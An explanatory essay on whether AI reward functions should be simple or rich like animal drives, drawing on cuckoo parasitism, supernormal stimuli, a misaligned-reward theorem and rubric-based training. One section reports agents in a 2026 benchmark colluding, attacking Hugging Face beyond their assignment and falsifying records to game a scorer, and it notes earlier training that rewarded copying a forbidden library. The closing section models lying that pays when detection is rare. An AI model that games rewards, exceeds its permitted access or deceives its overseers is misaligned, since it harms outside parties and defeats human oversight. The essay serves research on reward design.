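Learning delayed the collapse but couldn't prevent it, because the Ents were learning to pursue a reward that was killing them. In the surviving populations, the reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for a coin rose to the maximum of 1. Strong poisons killed all 12 populations before the reward could adjust.

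Bailey's result shows selection making a reward simpler by nearly removing a useless part. But the reward still had more parts than fitness alone, with separate values for food, offspring and pain. The result isn't a direct model of natural selection, because a mother's experience changed what her offspring inherited.

In all of these simulations, the researchers limited the kinds of reward that could compete. Singh and colleagues' thirst experiment needed only a few combinations of hunger and thirst, and the rewards of Bailey's Ents could never gain an eighth part. The results are good evidence that a limited learner benefits from rewards for intermediate goals. They don't show whether a reward with hundreds of conditions would have done better or worse than one with seven, and the argument for simple rewards depends on that comparison.

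### Miller's five reasons

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who criticised shard theory, doubts that a lack of computing power explains why brains don't maximise fitness directly. Even a honeybee has about a million neurons, which he thinks would be plenty for some fairly general strategy. He proposes five other reasons why a general reward for fitness would fail:

1. The cues an animal could use to predict its fitness are too unreliable to learn from.
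2. The reward would develop and teach too slowly to suit the animal's senses and movements.
3. Mutations and noise in the environment would disrupt it too easily.
4. Other animals could manipulate it too easily.
5. The animal itself could hack it too easily.

Mate choice is a convincing example of the first two. Mating with a sibling tends to produce less healthy descendants, but many animals die before seeing the result, and the rest couldn't trace it to its cause, so an animal can't learn from experience to avoid inbreeding in time to benefit. Selection can still favour an innate aversion, because animals that have one leave more descendants.

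The third reason is weaker, because every extra drive is also one more thing that mutations can damage. The last two don't clearly favour specific rewards either. Miller's own example of reward hacking involves a drive that is already quite specific. A male with a drive to ejaculate near females of his species could satisfy it without mating. Several drives might limit the damage by counteracting one another, but they might also give other animals more ways to manipulate the animal that has them.

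Miller concludes that evolution builds many specialised rewards, with separate ones for foraging, mating, predators, disease and social competition. He recommends dividing alignment in a similar way, with different solutions for a robot that looks after children and a system that shares energy with people. He also thinks the relative strength of an animal's motives settles conflicts between them, without a "master utility function".

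Byrnes disagrees with the last point, arguing that someone deciding between watching television and going to the gym will do one or the other, so the brain must combine hunger, tiredness, company and everything else into some overall judgement. Since any number of drives can feed into one total, this disagreement is mostly about how the brain combines drives, not how many it has.

The first two reasons apply to engineers only when good outcomes are hard to predict or slow to appear. A developer who trains a model on mathematics problems with checkable answers can reward correct answers directly. But the effects of medical advice may take years to show, so a developer would need to reward intermediate signs of quality. Miller's reasons support having such rewards, but they don't show how many conditions each reward should have.

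### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

In an animal that learns, selection changes the reward over generations, and learning changes behaviour within a lifetime. AI training could correspond to either process, and which one we compare it to affects what engineers should conclude from innate drives.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution, with the training objective as fitness and the trained network as a person. Evolution selected for fitness but produced people who often pursue other things, as their use of contraception shows. A trained network might likewise end up with goals that differ from its training objective. On this view, anything like an innate drive would form inside the network, and engineers wouldn't get to choose it.

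Byrnes prefers to compare training to learning within a lifetime. Under this comparison, the reward function corresponds to innate drives, and the people who write it play the role of evolution. Advice to make reward models as simple, or as elaborate, as innate drives makes sense only under this comparison.

Pope also favours the lifetime comparison. Evolution could change only the genome, whereas training changes a network's weights directly, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. Pope therefore thinks people's indifference to fitness is weak evidence about AI. He sees better evidence in how people's values relate to the rewards they received while growing up, and he finds that relationship fairly reassuring. Byrnes is less optimistic and accepts that there may be no reward function that leads to an aligned AI.

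Training a policy with a reward model is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because the policy learns from the reward model's scores much as an animal learns from its drives. But there is often a slower process too, in which developers train a model, notice what went wrong and change the reward model for the next version. The capture-the-flag system automated both processes. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest that the boundary between evolution and learning may not be sharp in brains either. They argue that patterns of neural activity could compete and copy themselves within a lifetime, and might even represent reward functions, though they say the mechanisms are still hypothetical.

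The numbers differ most for the slower process, evolution. Miller points out that it arrived at today's rewards through quadrillions of animals over more than 500 million years, and that most of their lineages died out, which is partly why living animals look well aligned with their genes. He thinks this should make people very cautious about expecting to get AI right in the first few attempts.

Byrnes replies that evolution solves every problem by enormous trial and error, including problems an engineer would find easy. Evolution took a very long time to produce a good lens, for instance, but an optician can grind one in an afternoon. The number of failures therefore doesn't show how hard it is to design a good reward. He agrees there may be no shortcut, but considers the question open.

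Byrnes reads the failures correctly, but they also show that evolved rewards work as well as they do because selection tested them on animals whose survival depended on the results. Many of Ackley and Littman's first creatures learned to destroy themselves, even though they had the same two-network design as their successors. An engineer who copied the form of innate drives, whether a few crude rules or hundreds of specialised ones, wouldn't get the benefit of that testing. Developers can test rewards far faster than evolution could, but they usually test a reward model against more human judgements, which are another proxy, whereas selection tested rewards directly against survival and reproduction.

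## How animals' drives are exploited

Anything that triggers a drive without providing the benefit the drive evolved to secure puts selection pressure on that drive. Geoffrey Miller argues that a general reward for fitness would fail, partly because other animals could manipulate it and the animal itself could hack it. A supporter of simple rewards could go further and argue that drives stayed simple because every extra condition would have given exploiters another feature to exploit. If that were right, heavily exploited animals should have simpler drives than animals that nothing exploits.

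Other organisms can imitate a drive's cues, a change in the environment can make those cues misleading, and an animal can learn to satisfy the drive without gaining anything. Much of the evidence comes from innate responses such as begging and feeding, and it's often unclear how far reward is involved. But these responses rely on the same kind of crude detector as drives, so their failures are still relevant to drives.

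### Gull chicks and a striped rod

Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch. The biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked. In 1950 they reported that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly looked like a gull. Biologists call an object a supernormal stimulus if it gets a stronger response than the natural one.

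Tinbergen's research on gulls is less tidy than textbooks suggest. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in an earlier experiment on the colour of the patch, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen had shown the red model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the data to allow for this. According to the abstract of a companion essay that ten Cate's former student Machteld (2013) posted on a lab blog, Tinbergen's accounts departed further from the original data with each publication.

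Ten Cate and colleagues used replicas of the models to run the experiment both as Tinbergen had done it and as he later described it. Red wasn't the favourite when the chicks saw it more often than the other colours, but it was when they saw all the models equally often. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he never did the experiment that would have justified it.

The rod result has held up better. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested the rod on a closely related species and also added the rod's features one at a time to an ordinary model head.

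| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four separate features added 0.1, 0.6, 3.5 and 6.7 pecks, or about 10.9 in total. The rod, which had all four, got 10.5 more pecks than the ordinary head. The chicks therefore responded roughly as if they were adding up points for each feature, whether or not the features were on a head. They did not need to see an eye or the outline of a face, since the rod had neither.

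The size of the effect depends on the conditions. When Ross-Smith started from the rod's features and removed them one at a time, the ordinary head got 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0. The other models in that test were all very attractive, which may have made the chicks peck more at everything. There was also a limit to how much exaggeration helped. Rods about 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick worked best, and the response was weaker at 10 millimetres.

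Learning can reduce this kind of error. In ten Cate's replication, the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately when they saw it more often. A crude detector may be good enough for a hatchling if experience soon corrects it. A stricter one might leave a chick hungry by preventing it from recognising its parent.

### Beer bottles and earlier springs

Wild gulls don't encounter striped rods, so the weakness in their response doesn't harm them. Ecologists call it an "evolutionary trap" when the environment changes and a cue that used to lead animals to good choices starts leading them to bad ones.

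In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. When Gwynne and Rentz put a few bottles out in the open, males flew over and mounted them. An upper limit on size or a requirement for the right scent would have prevented the mistake.

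Caribou have a similar problem with timing. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes how they time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. Their drive to migrate lacks a cue, such as temperature, that would indicate when the plants are growing.

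A more elaborate drive would have helped in each case only if it had included the right extra cue. As long as day length predicted plant growth well, a caribou that also responded to temperature would have gained little, so selection would have done little to preserve that response. A drive that required both cues could also fail badly when they disagreed, since the caribou might not migrate at all. Changed environments therefore show that simple drives are fragile, but not that drives with more conditions would have been safer.

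### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

Cuckoos have evolved to exploit other birds, and their hosts have evolved defences in response. A female common cuckoo removes one egg from a small bird's nest and lays her own in its place. The cuckoo chick hatches first and pushes everything else out of the nest. Its foster parents then feed it for about five weeks, while it grows to six times their weight.

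A cuckoo chick's size alone doesn't explain why its hosts bring it so much food (Davies, 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*). Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo, and the warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the chick played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo, and a recording of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect. A lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times a second, compared with about 0.3 times for a single reed warbler chick and about 3.6 times for a brood.

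In 1999, Kilner, Noble and Davies showed that host parents combine two cues, the area of open mouth they see and the rate of calling they hear. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to display, but it makes up for this by calling rapidly.

Suppose a brood of four earns 4 points for its mouths and 4 for its calls, and the parents bring food in proportion to the total. A cuckoo chick that earns only 2 points for its mouth can match the brood's total by earning 6 for its calls. It would get half as much food as the brood if the parents used sight alone, or if they used whichever score was lower. The exploit works because the parents add the two cues without checking that the number of mouths fits the amount of noise.

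The second cue presumably helps warblers feed their own chicks, or they wouldn't use it. A warbler chick also has less reason than a cuckoo to abuse it. If it called faster, it would make all the extra effort itself but share the extra food with its nestmates.

Even a cuckoo chick doesn't get as much food from its hosts as it could. They bring it about as much as they bring an average brood of their own, although they can work harder for a short time when researchers enlarge a brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may gain nothing by demanding food faster than its hosts can keep supplying it.

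### How exploitation makes hosts more selective

Comparisons between species directly test whether exploitation favours simple rules. Some small birds are unsuitable as cuckoo hosts because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds. These species rarely or never reject odd eggs, whereas most of the cuckoo's European hosts reject eggs that look unlike their own. Reed warblers are also more likely to reject an egg that appears at dawn, or before they have started laying. Exploitation therefore seems to have added conditions to the hosts' behaviour, the opposite of what the argument for simplicity predicts.

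Extra conditions can harm hosts, which sometimes throw out their own eggs by mistake. Davies and colleagues calculated these losses for reed warblers facing a cuckoo egg that closely resembles theirs. A normal clutch has four eggs, and a warbler that rejects eggs makes a mistake 30 percent of the time. If there is a cuckoo egg and the warbler correctly removes it, the warbler cracks half an egg of its own on average and is left with 2.5. If there is no cuckoo egg, the warbler loses 1.2 eggs with each mistake.

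| | Accepts all eggs | Rejects suspicious eggs |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo egg | 4 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = about 3.6 |
| Cuckoo egg | 0 | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 |

If p is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when

1.75 × p > 0.4 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 19 percent. Across Britain the figure is about 6 percent, so a reed warbler usually does better to accept a good forgery. Reed warblers accepted 97 percent of the model eggs that resembled their own. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56 percent. The sight of a cuckoo is an extra cue that makes the warblers suspicious mainly when suspicion is worth its cost.

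Warblers can also relax their defences quickly. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22 percent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 percent in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected an obviously foreign egg fell from 75 to 25 percent. Davies thinks this drop in rejection was too fast for genetic change and probably reflects flexible behaviour.

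The most useful cues for detecting an exploiter are those it currently copies badly. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* describes research on African hosts of the cuckoo-finch, another bird that lays in other species' nests. Differences in colour, the spread of the pattern and the size of the markings predicted which eggs the hosts rejected, and these traits also differed most between host and parasite eggs. This advantage may not last, since CORDIS's *Game on for host birds and parasitic cuckoos* describes hosts evolving new egg "signatures" and parasites evolving forgeries of them.

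Some simple rules probably survive because selection hasn't had time to improve them. Cowbirds are American birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests. Of 51 species tested as cowbird hosts, 27 rejected fewer than a quarter of the foreign eggs that researchers put in their nests. Grassland and scrub birds that have long lived with brown-headed cowbirds reject eggs more strongly than forest birds that met them recently. The survival of a simple rule is therefore weak evidence that a more complicated one would work worse.

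### When learning to recognise a cuckoo does more harm than good

The best case for simple drives comes from reed warblers, which will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own even if they can spot a foreign egg. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that they do so because learning to recognise chicks would be worse than accepting any chick in the nest.

Cuckoo hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo egg, they learn to accept both kinds. But a cuckoo chick soon has the nest to itself, so a host that learned to recognize chicks the same way would learn only the cuckoo's appearance and reject its own young in later years.

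In a simplified version of the model, a pair breeds twice, 20 percent of nests contain a cuckoo, and a nest without one produces four young. A pair that accepts every chick raises an average of 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, young each year. A pair that learns does equally well in the first year, because it accepts whatever hatches. In the second year, learning changes the result in only two cases, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent.

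| First year | Second year | Gain from learning to recognise eggs | Gain from learning to recognise chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own young | Cuckoo | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cuckoo | Own young | 0 | −4 |
| Average gain over all pairs | | 0.4 | −0.48 |

The gain of 2.5 holds if the host removes the right egg and each remaining egg produces a chick. The gain of 1 is a guess at what a pair could achieve by abandoning a cuckoo chick and nesting again, since the pair's own brood is already dead.

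For chicks, the average gain is

p × (1 − p) × (b − 4)

where b is the number of young that a pair gains by rejecting a cuckoo chick. Learning pays only if b is greater than 4. The proportion of nests with cuckoos affects the size of the loss, but it can't turn the loss into a gain, because a greater chance of meeting a cuckoo later comes with a greater chance of learning from one first.

The model also fits a pattern across species. Parasite chicks that grow up beside the host's young are more likely to resemble them. A parent that learns from such a nest accepts both kinds of chick instead of rejecting its own, so learning is much less risky. Hosts that learn this way would select for parasites whose chicks look like the hosts' own.

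Lotem's model supports the claim that an elaborate rule can work worse than a simple one, but the simple rule is no harder to exploit, and a cuckoo that hatches exploits it completely. The simple rule survives in the model because the learned alternative would do more damage than the cuckoo does. That damage comes from learning on examples the cuckoo has corrupted, so the argument doesn't apply to every condition that could be added to a simple rule.

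Grim (2011) stresses this limit in *Ejecting chick cheats*. The model assumes that first-time breeders can't recognise a parasite, but in many species they often reject foreign eggs. The model also doesn't apply to innate recognition. Researchers had recently filmed gerygone parents, which are Australian birds, picking up living cuckoo chicks and throwing them out. The parents made many mistakes in one study and none in another, which had a small sample. Fan-tailed gerygones sometimes eject a cuckoo chick before their own chicks hatch, and *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* takes this as evidence that they compare the cuckoo chick with a mental template.

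Grim prefers a different explanation for why so many hosts accept cuckoo chicks. A host that removes most cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so selection for recognising the chicks is weak. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner likewise argue in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that a new stage of the contest begins when cuckoos get past the defences against their eggs. On this view, an early defence can keep a later one simple even if the later one works poorly.

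Superb fairy-wrens avoid much of the difficulty by checking for a begging call that their chicks learn inside the egg, before a cuckoo can push them out of the nest. The parents feed the brood if they hear this "password" and abandon it if they don't, as *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* explains.

### Parasites that manipulate the brain

Some parasites change their hosts' behavior from inside. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, for example, can reduce a rat's fear of cats, and it can reproduce sexually only inside a cat. In *Invisible Designers* (2019), the psychologist Marco Del Giudice argues that pressure from such parasites has helped make brains complicated.

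If the level of one chemical controlled a behaviour, a parasite could manipulate that behaviour just by producing the chemical or something similar. Del Giudice groups the possible defences into four kinds: keeping parasites out of the brain, making manipulation require more of their resources, making the brain's signals more complex, and making its systems robust to interference. To make its signals more complex, a brain could respond to a combination of chemicals, or to the timing of pulses as well as the total amount. Redundant pathways would add robustness, because a parasite that disrupted one would leave others working.

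Suppose a behaviour depends on one chemical with four possible levels. A parasite that produces a random level will get it right one time in four. If the behaviour depends on three such chemicals, the chance of getting all three right falls to one in 64. Using more chemicals requires extra cells and energy, and gives the host's own signals more ways to go wrong. Del Giudice discusses metabolic and computational demands as limits on these defences.

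Del Giudice's argument is mostly theoretical, and it applies more to how a brain transmits a drive than to what the drive rewards. A hunger drive could use three chemicals to carry one simple message about an energy deficit. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect complicated machinery, which fits the variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, than to expect drives with many conditions.

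### Sugar, drugs and people who refuse them

An animal can learn to exploit its own drives by finding actions that bring reward without the usual benefit. Because digestion is slow, an innate reward for sweetness comes sooner than a reward for energy itself would, but it also lets people enjoy sweeteners that have no calories.

*Cellular Scaling Laws* notes that people also engineer products to activate these reward systems. Such products can be improved faster than a cuckoo's methods can evolve, because a food company can try many recipes in a year and keep those that people buy most, without waiting for a mutation.

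Drugs such as cocaine are harder to guard against because they act directly on the brain's dopamine system, so stricter conditions on taste, smell or the state of the stomach make no difference. In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of how this could distort learning. If a meal is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.3, the prediction error falls from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.49, and it almost disappears after ten meals. But if a drug forces an error of at least 0.5, its learned value keeps rising by at least 0.15 with every dose. Later experiments on rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, so it is probably too simple, but it shows how learning can continue indefinitely when the prediction error can't shrink to zero.

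Yet, as shard theorists point out, many people never take a drug that their drives would reward. Before anyone tries a drug, their value function has to estimate its effects from other sources, such as warnings or the sight of an addicted friend. Suppose someone's estimate is −2 and the reward would be 10. The estimate stays at −2 while they refuse the drug. If they took it once, a learning rate of 0.3 would change the estimate to

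−2 + 0.3 × (10 − (−2)) = 1.6

and they would now want to take it again. The refusal protects their values only as long as they keep refusing.

A learner that tried things at random would lose this protection. With a 1 percent chance of taking the drug on each occasion, it would have a 63 percent chance of trying it at least once in 100 occasions. People can do better because they foresee what the drug might do to them and avoid situations where they would be tempted.

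This is better evidence for having several drives than for keeping each one simple. Someone's fear of illness or wish for their family's approval can give the drug a negative value before they try it. A person whose only drive was for the pleasure of the drug's effects would have little reason to refuse it. But the drives don't need to be about drugs, since learning connects them to the drug.

### When an extra condition helps

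Adding a cue can make a drive harder or easier to exploit, depending largely on how the drive combines its cues. Suppose an exploiter can fake any given cue 10 percent of the time, and any given cue is missing from 5 percent of genuine cases. If the cues are independent, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Fakes accepted | Genuine cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two cues is enough | 19% | 0.25% |
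| Both cues are necessary | 1% | 9.75% |

A drive is easier to exploit when there is another way to get the same reward. Adding scores together can also make exploitation easier, as when reed warblers combine mouths and calls. Requiring both cues makes exploitation harder, but the animal then rejects more of what it needs. This is worthwhile when exploitation is common and harmful compared with those mistakes, as in the egg calculation. An animal that has to learn the cue also needs examples that the exploiter hasn't corrupted.

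The figure of 1 percent assumes that the exploiter doesn't search for cases where both cues fail together. Selection does make cuckoos search, but slowly, and the hosts keep learning and evolving in the meantime. A female lays about eight eggs a season, and a rejected egg doesn't show which spot was the wrong colour. Cuckoos may also match one host at the expense of another. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that young cuckoos sounded like their main host, but those raised by a secondary host mostly didn't sound like that host.

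A reward model faces a much more direct search, because training pushes the policy towards higher scores, often while the reward model stays frozen. A cuckoo needs foster parents that can keep feeding it, but the policy has no equivalent need, so nothing in the search itself favours restraint. A rule that stops 99 percent of fakes could protect a warbler well. But if a reward model has such a rule and the policy finds one answer in the 1 percent it misses, training makes similar answers more likely.

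## What a simple reward leaves out

The best argument for richer rewards is that a policy can do harm without exploiting any error in its reward function, if the function leaves out something people value. An agent that gets no reward for protecting something has no reason to protect it, and may have a reason to use it up.

### Why an ignored value can fall without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this worry as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point an agent can raise one only by lowering another. The person gives the agent a reward that rises with some features and leaves out at least one. The agent then increases this reward towards the highest value it can reach.

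Suppose a video site cares about watch time and its users' well-being, and both depend on the same 16 units of screen space. Reaching level s of either one takes 2^s units, so

2^(watch time) + 2^(well-being) ≤ 16

The true value of the site is the sum of the two levels, but the reward counts only watch time.

| Watch time (the reward) | Space left over | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
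| 1 | 14 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.9 | 1.07 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 3.99 | 0.11 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.999 | 0.011 | −6.5 | −2.5 |

At first the agent does some good, because watch time starts low and can be raised with little harm to well-being. Once watch time passes 3, each further increase takes away more well-being than it adds. Watch time can never reach 4, but getting closer always increases the reward slightly, so the agent keeps raising it and well-being falls without limit.

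Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed reward that ignores some of the features that matter eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored feature must be able to fall far enough.

Even in the highest-reward state that the person would still accept, the agent can increase the reward by slightly lowering an ignored feature and using the freed resources on a rewarded one. The agent is therefore never heading for that state.

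The theorem supports rich rewards less than it first appears to. It applies equally to a reward that covers one feature out of 100 and a reward that covers 99, and even in the second case the omitted feature can fall without limit. Adding features helps only if the reward becomes complete or the agent stops optimising early enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that keep the reward short. One is to make the agent leave unchanged the features that the reward ignores. The other is for the person to keep replacing the reward as circumstances change. The video site, for example, should reward watch time only until it reaches 3. With both remedies and some further assumptions, a reward that covers only two features at a time can lead to the best possible state. But the person has to know which features matter most at each moment, and the agent has to work slowly enough for the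 person to react and must not interfere with updates to the reward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can attack software with a known weakness. To pass a task, an agent had to submit secret data as proof that it had broken in. The score depended only on whether the data was correct, not on how the agent had obtained it, whether the agent had stayed inside its test environment, or whether the agent had harmed anyone else.

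With help from Redwood Research, the evaluation organisation METR investigated what happened next. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

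Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

An evaluation doesn't train a model, so the agents can't have learned to act this way from their ExploitGym score. But OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward. This general kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the damage.

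The agents thought the scorer checked more than it did, so the incident isn't simply a case of a reward that left too much out. They had soon found a way to produce correct data without doing the tasks, and the real scorer would have accepted that data. But they wrongly believed that it also checked how they had obtained the data. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get round this imaginary check. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

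A second criterion therefore gave these agents something else to fake, although one they could have met honestly might have worked better. OpenAI plans to add reward models for alignment throughout its reinforcement learning, which would make its rewards richer. Part of the remedy lies outside the reward, since OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's consumer products.

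### Writing the criteria down

Developers can put more criteria into a reward by writing them in plain language. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model reads a principle and picks which of two answers fits it better. A reward model then learns from many of these choices. A rubric is more specific. It is a checklist, often written for a single question, that a judging model applies to each answer.

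Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In one version, the judging model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe course is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies their training weights to two invented answers. One calculates the 780-unit dose and recommends giving it all at once, and the other recommends the safe dose in a single sentence.

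| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends the safe first dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the test result as a reason for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
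| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.19** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward, even though the rubric mentions safety several times, because a weighted sum lets points for arithmetic make up for a harmful dose. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weighted sums brittle. In their best version, the judging model sees the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10.

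Compared with asking for a mark without a rubric, this version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and up to 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is the cleaner evidence because the science questions have known answers. HealthBench responses are marked using rubrics, as in training, and the same judging model did the marking in both.

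A further comparison used 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

| What the judging model had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

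A reference answer alone therefore provided about two thirds of the largest gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer to the question contains, whether or not that comes as a checklist. This would also explain why a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics tailored to each question.

In a separate test, adding more criteria helped only a little. Full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for rubrics with only the essential criteria. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important gave the best result, 38.8%. A similar set-up had scored 35.9% in the earlier comparison, so a difference of one or two points may not mean much.

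Training with rubrics can also improve the wrong things. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The gains on a separate instruction-following test were not statistically significant.

### Adding criteria one at a time

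The best follow-up from 2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues), starts with one criterion in the reward and adds another at regular intervals. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of answers on each criterion, and an answer's reward is the weighted share of comparisons it wins.

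They chose the interval by training models to write stories on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This decline is what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, although nobody has shown that competition for a shared resource caused it. Changing the reward before the decline starts also resembles their advice to keep updating it.

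Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria for every HealthBench question and compared several methods, all starting from the same model. The "consensus" column covers only questions whose criteria several medical professionals had checked.

| Training method | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Rubrics specific to each question | 13.52% | 10.52% |
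| Criteria added in turn, each answer scored separately | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Criteria added in turn, answers compared in pairs | 14.60% | 25.38% |

Thirteen general criteria did slightly better than tailored rubrics on the full set and much better on the subset. The order of training can therefore make up for a less detailed reward. In creative writing, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and comparing answers in pairs accounted for more of the gain.

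How the criteria combine also matters. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points can give the same reward to answers that pass quite different criteria. They instead use a statistical model from exam design, which estimates an answer's underlying quality from the pattern of criteria it passes and fails. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than their standard baseline, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and scientific criteria.

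### Opposing drives and the snake pit

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko blame the alignment problem on under-specified rewards, which they think lack a system of checks and balances made up of many opposing drives. A mouse with only a hunger drive would keep eating in the open while a hawk circled overhead. Fear adds a term for the danger from predators, which the hunger drive does not include.

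The idea fits the theorem, but Chen and Macosko don't test it, and it is less clear that language models lack such a balance. A reward model fitted to human judgements already penalises an answer for being rude, wrong or far too long, even though it outputs only one number. It leaves out whatever the judges couldn't see or didn't consider.

An argument by Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for his help, counts against adding dimensions for their own sake. He made it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), in reply to a different proposal by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They suggest a neural network that combines many measurable signals into a reward and adjusts the combination to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

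Byrnes replies that a powerful agent could raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. User feedback could correct the combination of signals, but only if some combination is safe. If every setting in a 100-dimensional space of rewards leads to dangerous behaviour, he argues, a clever way of adjusting the settings won't help.

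This is a sound objection to counting dimensions, but it depends on the claim that every setting is bad. Byrnes supports that claim with examples and a general argument about agents without social drives, but doesn't prove it. He also thinks human social drives show that better reward functions exist, so his disagreement with Chen and Macosko may be small, since they too want rewards modelled on what evolution produced.

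### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes's main reason for expecting every setting to fail is that the signals all come from outward behaviour and its results. Suppose a lie gains a policy 1 point, and the reward function subtracts 10 points whenever it detects one. On average, a lie then earns

1 − 10 × chance of detection

A lie loses a point on average if the reward function detects 20% of lies, but gains half a point if it detects only 5%. A rule meant to penalise only getting caught would produce the same scores, so the policy could not learn from them whether the designer meant to penalise lying itself.

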